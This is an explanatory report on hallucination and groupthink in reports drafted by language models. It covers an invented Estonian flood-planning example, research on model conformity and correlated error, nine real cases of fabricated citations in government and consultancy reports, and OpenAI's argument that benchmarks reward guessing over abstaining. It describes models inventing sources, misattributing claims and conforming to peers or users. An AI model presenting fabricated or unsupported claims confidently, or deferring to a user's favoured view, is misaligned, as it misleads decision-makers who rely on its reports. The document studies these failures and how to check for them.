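# Hallucination and groupthink in reports written by language models, and how to verify them

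## What goes wrong when a language model writes the analysis

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and officials, consultants and executives use them to draft briefings, risk assessments and policy reports. The two failures that matter most in that work are hallucination and groupthink. Hallucination occurs when a model produces invented or unsupported content in the same confident prose as everything else. Groupthink occurs when several models, or several runs of one model, produce the same untested answer and a reader mistakes their agreement for confirmation.

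### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, a few thousand times for a four-page briefing. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a low but nonzero one. This process does not include looking up the answer.

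The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar, style and a great deal of information, but the text has no labels marking statements as true or false (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. OpenAI argues that standard training and grading also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer,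 which helps most with mathematics, code and other problems where each step can be checked.

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, and the model keeps no record of which document each piece of information came from. Developers compensate by connecting the model to other software, most importantly web search. A research agent is a model that plans, searches, reads and writes a cited report over many steps. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce this process to three actions. The agent can search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch, which returns the text of one page; or stop. It searches and fetches repeatedly to collect documents, then stops and writes the report from the question and those documents.

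Larger systems divide the work among agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one in which an orchestrator writes a plan and a task list, reader agents go through documents in parallel and extract snippets tagged with their sources, aggregator agents condense the snippets into short reports, and a writer agent produces the final text with citations. Commercial products differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), research agents increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

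Search gives a language model more sources for its facts, but the model still generates the report token by token, with the retrieved material as part of the text it continues. A sentence in the report may therefore be based on a retrieved page, on something the model learned in training, or only on what such sentences usually look like.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that the sources supplied to the model do not support. Researchers first used the word for text that did not match an input document, such as a summary containing something absent from the original. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how they later extended it to false statements about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls false statements "factuality" hallucinations and unsupported ones "faithfulness" hallucinations.

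*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition of hallucination determines what a benchmark measures. The choice of definition therefore matters to anyone comparing published rates. A benchmark can test faithfulness using only the source, but to test truth it needs an outside authority on the facts.

An invented case shows how far the two can come apart. An official gives a model one document, a survey of flood planning in 60 Estonian municipalities, and asks for a paragraph. According to the survey, 18 of the 60 have an approved plan. The survey's designers did not ask why the others have none. Its introduction also contains a slip, giving 2007 as the year Estonia joined the European Union (it was 2004). The model writes:

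> Estonia, which joined the European Union in 2007, has a gap in its flood planning. The survey found that only 18 of 60 municipalities have an approved plan, and that lack of money is the main obstacle. Tamm and Lepik reached the same conclusion in the *Baltic Journal of Civil Protection*.

| Claim in the paragraph | Compared with the world | Compared with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia joined the EU in 2007 | False | Supported |
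| 18 of 60 municipalities have a plan | True | Supported |
| The survey found lack of money to be the main obstacle | Money may well be the obstacle, but the survey made no such finding | Unsupported |
| Tamm and Lepik reached the same conclusion | False: there is no such article | Absent |

A checker who has only the survey will miss the wrong date, and one who relies on general knowledge may accept the sentence about money, which sounds right and could even be true of Estonia. That sentence is a misattribution, a claim credited to a real source that does not support it. The article by Tamm and Lepik is a fabrication, a hallucination of something that does not exist, such as a study, quotation or case.

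The second sentence of the paragraph also joins a sound figure to an unsound explanation, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them. Checkers therefore break a text into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can mark individually as supported or unsupported. A verifier is a program or model that checks such a claim against a source. It can't detect errors in the source itself, so even a perfect verifier would approve 2007 if given this survey.

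A model can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. When OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of their researchers, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Abstaining would have done no harm. A model can also give an answer and state how confident it is. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. If a model marks 100 statements as 90% certain and about 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, readers who rely on the label will trust the statements too much.

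### Groupthink, in committees and in models

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in 1971. In *Groupthink*, he wanted to explain how President Kennedy and a group of very able advisers approved the Bay of Pigs landing, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He blamed a way of thinking that takes over when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that the members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. One adviser, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, set out strong objections in a memorandum and then kept largely quiet in the meetings. At the most crucial meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their vote but did not call on Schlesinger.

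Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink, among them a sense of invulnerability, self-censorship, pressure on doubters and an illusion of unanimity. The illusion of unanimity is the most relevant to reports. When people who respect one another's opinions reach a unanimous view, each tends to feel that it must be true. At the Bay of Pigs meetings, Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely differing assumptions about the plan, but the group still appeared to agree because the main participants never laid out their reasoning.

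Janis's theory of groupthink has not held up well as an account of committees. In *Groupthink*, Aldag (2022) describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two results came out as predicted, and seven went significantly in the opposite direction. Janis held that groupthink should be diagnosed only when practically all of its symptoms are present. The only sense of the word that is useful for language models is the looser everyday one, over-reliance on agreement, which Aldag accepts as long as nobody treats an instance of it as proof of the full theory.

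Among language models, as in the groups Janis studied, agreement can take the place of testing. The causes differ, since a model has no loyalty to a group or fear of exclusion from one, and nothing in it corresponds to the cohesion, stress of crisis or belief in the group's own morality that Janis described. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates among open-weight models, some of them small, and found premature consensus in 71% of the debates that ended in a wrong answer, against 20% of those that ended in a right one.

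Models may agree more readily than people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, matched groups of models to 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle, and started each model with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. The model groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by at least 34 percentage points after accounting for people who never spoke, but their consensus did not track accuracy.

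Groupthink in language models means converging on an answer without testing it independently. The term covers homogeneity, correlated error and conformity, which have different causes and need different remedies.

Homogeneity is similar output from separate models, or from repeated runs of one model, where many answers would be reasonable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers clustered around the idea that time is a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 604 of 750 answers (80.5%). They dispute much of the original analysis, including its description of the answers as two clusters, but not the concentration itself. They also note that nobody collected human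 answers for comparison, so we don't know how much more uniform models are than people. In a report, the same tendency would affect which options are listed, which risks are chosen or how the question is framed.

When a question has a right answer, the danger is correlated error, which means that different models tend to get the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answer. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this as its baseline for such questions. Real models agree far more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question on its test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right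 answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Neither of these requires any contact between the models, but conformity does. A model conforms when it changes its answer towards that of a majority or of the user without new evidence. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. In 13.3% of trials, the model abandoned the answer it had given alone and adopted theirs. This rose to 16.7% when the model was told that it and its peers belonged to the same group, and fell to 4.2% when the peers were assigned to a different group, distinguished only by an arbitrary colour, although the evidence on the question was identical throughout. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate without group labels to 6.7%. In the classic experiment on which the design draws, people without group labels conformed in 32% of cases.

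Having each model answer before it sees the others' answers prevents the models from conforming to one another, but it doesn't correct a misconception that they all acquired in training.

The user is also part of the group. *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by two instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College, warns that a compliant assistant and a leader with a favoured plan can reinforce each other's biases. The article makes an argument but provides no measurements. In the mechanism it describes, the assistant conforms to the user, and this can begin with the wording of the request.

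### From request to decision

Suppose a minister must decide whether to pay for municipal flood plans, and an official asks a research agent for a briefing on why so few municipalities have one. The question presupposes an obstacle. The agent fetches a dozen pages, but they contain little about causes, and the briefing needs a section on them. Yu and colleagues describe how an agent can fill such a gap with what the model absorbed in training and present the result as part of the synthesis. They also describe agents that ignore a conflict between sources and rely on whichever source they encountered first or found most prominent. The official receives a draft that names money as the cause, and can't tell from it whether the agent did either of these things.

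The draft then goes to a reviewer, who usually doesn't receive the log of searches and discarded pages. The reviewer can judge the draft's structure, tone and plausibility in one reading, but checking its claims means opening every source, which may take longer than the drafting did. A reviewer short of time may ask a second model whether the analysis is sound. If that model learned the same misconception, it will approve the error. It may also conform to the first model's conclusion because it sees that conclusion before reaching its own. Meanwhile another department commissions a paper from another model, and both papers list the same four policy options. The minister's advisers count this as two analyses in agreement and never see the options that both models missed.

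The minister reads the report last and has the least information for judging it. In a human draft, clumsy sentences and careless slips often suggest careless research. A model's draft lacks those signs, even when its facts are wrong. OpenAI explains that spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so models stop making errors in them as they grow, but arbitrary and rarely mentioned facts follow no learnable pattern.

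Readers trust citations more than they should. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews experiments in which sources raised people's confidence in an answer, and others in which people often left the links unopened. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the answer, though some still relied on it too much. In an experiment that included randomly chosen citations, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that readers who checked citations trusted the answers less. After checking, they trusted answers with random citations no more than answers with none. That comparison rests on only 193 checked questions, and sceptical readers may simply check more. A minister with ten minutes to read a report will not open the sources, and a footnote looks the same whether or not its source supports the sentence.

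A correct answer can come from an invalid process, as Yu and colleagues stress, and a wrong answer gives little indication of which step failed. They therefore diagnose agents from the full record of searches, fetched pages and intermediate reasoning. In the flood case, that record would show that none of the pages the agent opened gave a reason for the missing plans. The minister, however, has two pages of clear prose that identify money as the main obstacle, and a budget line that would remove it.

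## Cases in which fabricated content reached governments and clients

The Estonian flood briefing is invented, but reports with the same faults have reached ministers, parliaments and paying clients. Between May 2025 and November 2026, journalists, academics and one software company found false or badly garbled sources in the publications of nine organisations. Three were public bodies writing in their own name, two were national firms of the consultancy Deloitte working for governments, and four were consultancies publishing to attract business. Some admitted that a language model contributed to the errors. Others denied it or left the question open, so evidence that a source is false doesn't establish that a model caused the error.

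### Documents that governments wrote themselves

In May 2025 the Trump administration released its Make Our Children Healthy Again assessment, a report on chronic disease in children. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., led the commission that produced it and praised its "gold-standard" science. *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (Freedman, 2025) says the commission cited 522 studies in 73 pages. Reporters at NOTUS checked the references and contacted the listed authors. Their article, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, identified seven sources that appear not to exist, and a researcher named as an author of one of them denied having written it. The commission had also misinterpreted some real studies.

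Science's *Officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children's health* adds that NOTUS had found dozens of smaller errors, such as broken links and wrong issue numbers. The White House downplayed the problems and posted a corrected version of the report, and the health department said its substance had not changed. Outside experts saw signs of a language model in the references. One of them, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, told PolitiFact that without disclosure or verification, readers cannot know whether such information is based on real evidence.

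South Africa's draft national policy on AI passed through the cabinet with invented sources in its reference list. The government published it on 10 April 2026 for comment until 10 June (Nozulela, 2026). The news outlet News24 then found that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious, and an internal review confirmed that the draft contained invented sources. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it in April, though the formal notice of withdrawal, quoted by ITWeb, is dated 12 June. His "most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. Malatsi refused to call this a mere technical issue and promised to hold those responsible to account.

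Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious of two reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published in October and November 2025. Passages seemed inconclusive to them, and links to the cited sources did not work. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to Der Spiegel figures repeated in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

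A dead link is weak evidence of fabrication, because organisations rearrange their websites. The researchers had stronger evidence in a supposed Microsoft address that contained "APT29", a common name for a Russian hacking group. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, so it was unlikely to use the other name in its own address. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said, "All it would have taken was one click." ENISA took responsibility for "deficiencies", blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions.

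The agency's correction is hard to follow. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the October report, analyzes 4,875 incidents drawn mainly from open sources and uses footnotes to substantiate the agency's assessments. Its current version ends with a log of two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, which both read "References edited". Someone who relied on the first version can't tell from the log which references changed, or whether a particular assessment lost its source.

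### Reports that governments paid for

The best-documented case is Deloitte's work for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, because two departments released the correspondence under freedom of information law. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses an IT system to automate penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. A welfare academic tipped off a journalist, who sent the department a list of suspect references on 22 August.

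The list in the papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations began with two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. She confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. A journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but Deloitte had given it a different title and used it to justify a design principle for the system. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article actually argues against excessive conditionality in welfare.

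Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Department of Finance released. Its staff had finished the review and were preparing the text for publication when they gave a generative AI tool the complete source list and draft citations, and told it to complete the citations according to a style guide. They also asked it to shorten their summary of a Federal Court case. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own platform, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Even in a seemingly clerical task like completing citations, a model may invent missing details, such as a plausible title.

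Deloitte had trained the team to review all output against the source material. Staff reviewed it before publication and corrected some errors but missed others. This failure of human review is a more useful warning to other organisations than if nobody had checked.

The letter is Deloitte's own account of its conduct, and its client disputed part of it. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. Her department had agreed in advance to AI being used for a different task, analysing the system's computer code.

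Deloitte then reviewed the report again under its chief risk officer. It corrected footnotes, revised the faulty summary of the court case and added the agreed use of AI to the methodology. Region reported that the new version, published on 3 October, removed more than a dozen of the earlier errors. Deloitte insisted that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations. The department agreed that the substance of the report was still valid, but a critic quoted by RealKM (2025) said that nobody could trust recommendations based on an undisclosed and flawed method.

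Deloitte's refund was A$97,587.11 including tax, the final instalment of its contract, which Rishniw asked it to repay in her letter of 8 September. The finance department later gave a Senate hearing the same figure to the nearest dollar, according to Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The refund was about 22% of the contract's value of roughly A$440,000. Press accounts conflict, and Raconteur gives the whole A$440,000 as the "partial refund". The US$290,000 also reported is the contract's value in American dollars, as Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) shows. At the same exchange rate, the refund was about US$64,000.

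A month after the Australian refund became public, The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, found at least four false citations in a second Deloitte report. The provincial government had commissioned the report, a plan for its health workforce. Deloitte Canada stood by the recommendations and said that staff had used AI selectively to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report. According to AB magazine, an accountancy journal, Deloitte acknowledged the errors and submitted amended reports in both countries.

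### Reports written to win clients

Consultancies also publish free reports, which they call thought leadership, to show expertise and attract work. Most of the evidence about false sources in these reports comes from *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations.

Its first target was *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes that EY Canada published in late 2025 under the names of two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero classed 16 of the 27 citations as hallucinations and published the count in a news release. Going Concern also reported it in *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. One of the 16 cited a McKinsey report on loyalty economics that does not exist. GPTZero found the exact title in the source list of a blog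 post from six months earlier, so the model or person who compiled EY's list may have copied a fabrication from the web.

The numbers in EY's report also contradicted each other. The executive summary put the value of all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and the share that went unused at 30 to 50%. On page 10, the unused points alone were worth $200 billion. If at most half of all points go unused, the total would have to be at least $400 billion. A reader could have caught this without checking any sources. EY Canada withdrew the report and told Information Age that it was reviewing the circumstances of its publication.

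KPMG International's *Total Experience*, published in October 2025, described how companies around the world were using AI agents to serve customers. All 45 of its citations were attached to case studies of particular countries. GPTZero judged that five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had altered titles or false details but still led to a recognisable source, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero expected KPMG's defenders to speak of "formatting issues", the phrase the White House press secretary had used about the children's health assessment.

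Unsupported claims were a bigger problem than the formatting. GPTZero compared the 33 sources it could trace with the claims KPMG had cited them for, and its labels add up to 12 that supported the claim, seven that partly supported it and 14 that did not. For a claim about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, KPMG cited a page on which "agents" meant human staff. For a claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents, it cited a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. The accuracy of a citation was also a poor guide to whether the source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a page that fully supported what KPMG had written, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinations.

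The Financial Times verified the errors in KPMG's report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, the Swiss railways and Transport for London disputed KPMG's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report, as described in Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*. This is the best supported of the four consultancy cases because the organisations' denials don't depend on anyone's software or on a definition of hallucination.

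PwC Middle East published reports whose citations were mostly genuine but often did not support the claims. GPTZero examined four reports from 2024 to 2026 and found only four citations that met its definition of hallucinated. *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes the reports as written to drum up consulting work. The worst passage claimed that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse. The footnotes led mostly to government home pages, and none of the sources mentioned the framework. Another PwC report put the number of public charging points for electric vehicles in China at 13 million, but the figure in its source was 3.58 million.

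GPTZero established that PwC gave no evidence that the four governments used the framework. Its conclusion that PwC appeared to have hallucinated an entire product goes further than its evidence, because GPTZero also found that PwC Australia had run surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023. GPTZero also found a web address in one reference list with a tag naming ChatGPT as its origin, which shows that somebody got the link from ChatGPT, but not who or what wrote the text.

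In the most recent case, in November 2026, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. The firm attributed the errors in one of them, on agriculture, to human error and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. It said the other two were not official Accenture publications. The Tech Times UK headline *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) nevertheless places all 31 in a single report. Two days later, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in one paper.

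### Limits of the record

The counts from the nine cases do not measure the same thing.

| Publication | Count | What the count covers | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health assessment | 7 of 522 | Sources that appear not to exist | NOTUS |
| Deloitte, Australia | More than 12 | Errors removed from the corrected version | An academic and a newspaper; Deloitte found more on review |
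| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 4 | False citations | The Independent |
| ENISA | 26 of 492 | Wrong footnotes in one of two reports | University researchers |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | Fictitious references | News24 |
| EY Canada | 16 of 27 | Citations classed as hallucinations | GPTZero |
| KPMG | 5 of 45 | Accurate citations | GPTZero |
| PwC Middle East | 4 in four reports | Citations classed as hallucinations | GPTZero |
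| Accenture | 31 in three papers | Citations flagged as false | GPTZero |

As percentages, the figures range from 1.3% for the American assessment to 59% for EY, but averaging them would be meaningless. KPMG's share of bad citations is 36% counting only those GPTZero classed as hallucinations, and 89% counting every citation that was less than accurate. PwC's count is low, but one of its false claims may be the most serious of all.

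The cases also don't show how common errors are in reports generally, because nobody knows how many reports written with a language model contain fabrications that no one has noticed. GPTZero runs an automated search through consultancies' public reports and publishes the suspicious ones individually. This is a good way to find bad reports, but not to measure how common they are. The search can't cover confidential briefings or errors that staff caught before publication, like those Deloitte's reviewers removed from the Australian report. Measuring how much worse things have become would also require a comparison with reports from before language models, since people misquote sources too.

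In all nine cases, outsiders reported the errors after publication. Even the Australian finance department, which oversees government contracts, learned of Deloitte's errors from the press. This pattern may partly arise because an organisation that finds its own mistake can correct it without the public learning of it. Still, the authors' checks failed each time, and no client or cabinet is known to have caught the errors before outsiders did.

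GPTZero has a commercial interest in what it finds. It ends its investigations by inviting readers to try its product, and it announced in the subject line of its news release on EY that the report was 72% AI-generated. The company says that its citation checker catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but concedes a higher rate of false alarms because the tool flags anything it can't verify online. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that checking whether a cited paper exists is a different problem from guessing whether a machine wrote a text, for which critics have often faulted detectors. He is right, since anyone can search for the missing McKinsey report but nobody outside EY can check the 72% figure. GPTZero's estimate that one PwC report was entirely AI-generated also rose from 84% to 100% when the company left out the references and other end matter.

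The entries in two public registers of AI incidents add little independent confirmation because both rely on GPTZero's investigation. The summary in OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, states without qualification that AI generated KPMG's false material. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system used and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed.

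The cases are also somewhat dated as evidence about the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were already old when Deloitte's errors became public, and few of the other organisations have named the system they used, if they used one. The cases are better evidence of how organisations check their work than of how often a current model invents a source.

### Effects on decisions

Nobody has shown that a government or client made a different decision because it relied on one of these fabrications. The largest known consequences came from the discovery of the errors. South Africa lost its draft policy and the accompanying comment period, Deloitte lost the final instalment of its fee, and EY and KPMG withdrew their reports. Officials in Washington and Canberra changed the references but kept the conclusions.

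The people who declared the conclusions sound had written or commissioned them, so their assurance is weak evidence that the fabrications did no harm. If a finding survives the removal of its source, either other evidence supports it or it never depended on that source. In its letter to the department, Deloitte listed the kinds of edits it made but not the evidence that now supports each recommendation. This omission matters for the Carney article, which Deloitte had cited to support a specific design principle.

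False claims also spread beyond a report's first readers. The Canberra Times cited EY's report in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried, and GPTZero showed that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated the report's claims. Effects on private decisions are even harder to trace. A bank that bought an AI agent after reading what KPMG wrote about UBS would have no reason to announce it, and might never learn that UBS had disputed the story.

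## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

A language model can produce falsehoods even if everything it learned from was true. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published a mathematical argument for this in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments. The paper argues that hallucinations begin in pretraining because no finite body of text contains every fact, and that they survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

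### Judging statements and producing them

Judging whether a statement is valid looks easier than writing a valid one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will produce many errors if its probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are valid.

Imagine every plausible statement a model could produce, divided into valid statements and errors. The generation error rate is the probability that the model produces an error. Now set the model a test. Half of the test statements come from the kind of text the model is learning to imitate, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. The model acts as judge by means of the probability it assigns to each statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The misclassification rate is the share of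 test statements on which the verdict is wrong. The theorem then reads:

> generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose there are 1,000 possible errors. Each makes up 1/2,000 of the test, but the model accepts an error only if it would produce that error more than 1/1,000 of the time. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

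A judge can also err by rejecting valid statements. If the rejected ones make up 30% of the original text, they make up 15% of the test. If a model imitates the text well, about 30% of its output will be statements that it would reject as a judge. Each valid statement among them makes up at most 1/1,000 of the output, so if errors far outnumber valid statements, nearly all of that 30% must be errors.

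The last term, δ, measures how well the model imitates the original text, as the gap between the accepted statements' share of the model's output and their share of that text. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and it concerns the model's internal probabilities, not the confidence it expresses in words. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because further training would scale the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down if that improved the model's predictions.

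Suppose a model must name the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in its training data. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. The wrong dates make up half the test and the true date makes up the other half, so rejecting every date gives a misclassification rate of 1/2. δ is zero because the model accepts nothing. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. Einstein's birthday, by contrast, appears so often in the training data that the model accepts the true date, and an error rate of zero is consistent with the theorem.

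The proof assumes a finite set of statements and error-free training text. Its result is informative only when errors greatly outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Mistakes in real training data would raise the error rate. The proof doesn't require a model to predict one word at a time or to use a transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

A model can misjudge statements because it lacks the facts, but also because it is badly suited to the task. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is one. Models process text as tokens, which often combine several letters, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

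### Facts that appear only once

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the theory yields a rate based on singletons, which are questions that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. In a training set of ten statements about birthdays, five might give Einstein's birthday, three Marie Curie's, and one each the birthdays of two local councillors. The singleton rate would then be 2/10, or 20%.

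Alan Turing used such counts to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. His estimate is the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. In the example, about 20% of further statements about birthdays would concern people whom the training data never mention. The model can only guess their birthdays, and it will almost always guess wrong, so its error rate should be about 20%. It may still get the two councillors' birthdays right, since it may have memorised them. The councillors matter because they indicate how much of the subject the training data have missed.

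Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without questions or abstentions. The newer theorem includes both. With N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Ten statements are far too few for this formula, because the third term alone would be about 15. With 100 million statements about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the minimum error rate is about 18%, less δ. With one million statements, the minimum drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model could keep its errors to about 20% with 100 million statements, so the bound is close to the best such a model can achieve. They report that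 experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

This explanation doesn't fit invented references well, though they were the most common fault in the nine cases of the previous section. A published work appears many times on web pages, in CVs and in bibliographies, so the singleton rate for publications should be low. Yet models have invented many references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how many false references to expect.

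### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could teach a pretrained model to abstain when it would otherwise have to guess, but the way developers measure progress discourages this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess never scores lower than abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

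Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

Results from two older OpenAI models show the effect on rankings. The same researchers tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead, with −4.8 per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

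Benchmarks influence models partly because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and versions. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks have this influence but don't measure it. The effect is more direct when the grading rule is also the reward in training. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that a right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention and a hallucination the same score, so training doesn't favour the abstention. In its experiments, this kind of reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero.

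### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t.

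At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer held with 60% confidence has an average score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain and score 0. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
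| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, familiar from school examinations. Stating the penalty in the question is newer, and Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. If the question states the required confidence, one model can adapt to every use. Otherwise, a cautious model may suit some users better and a bold one others.

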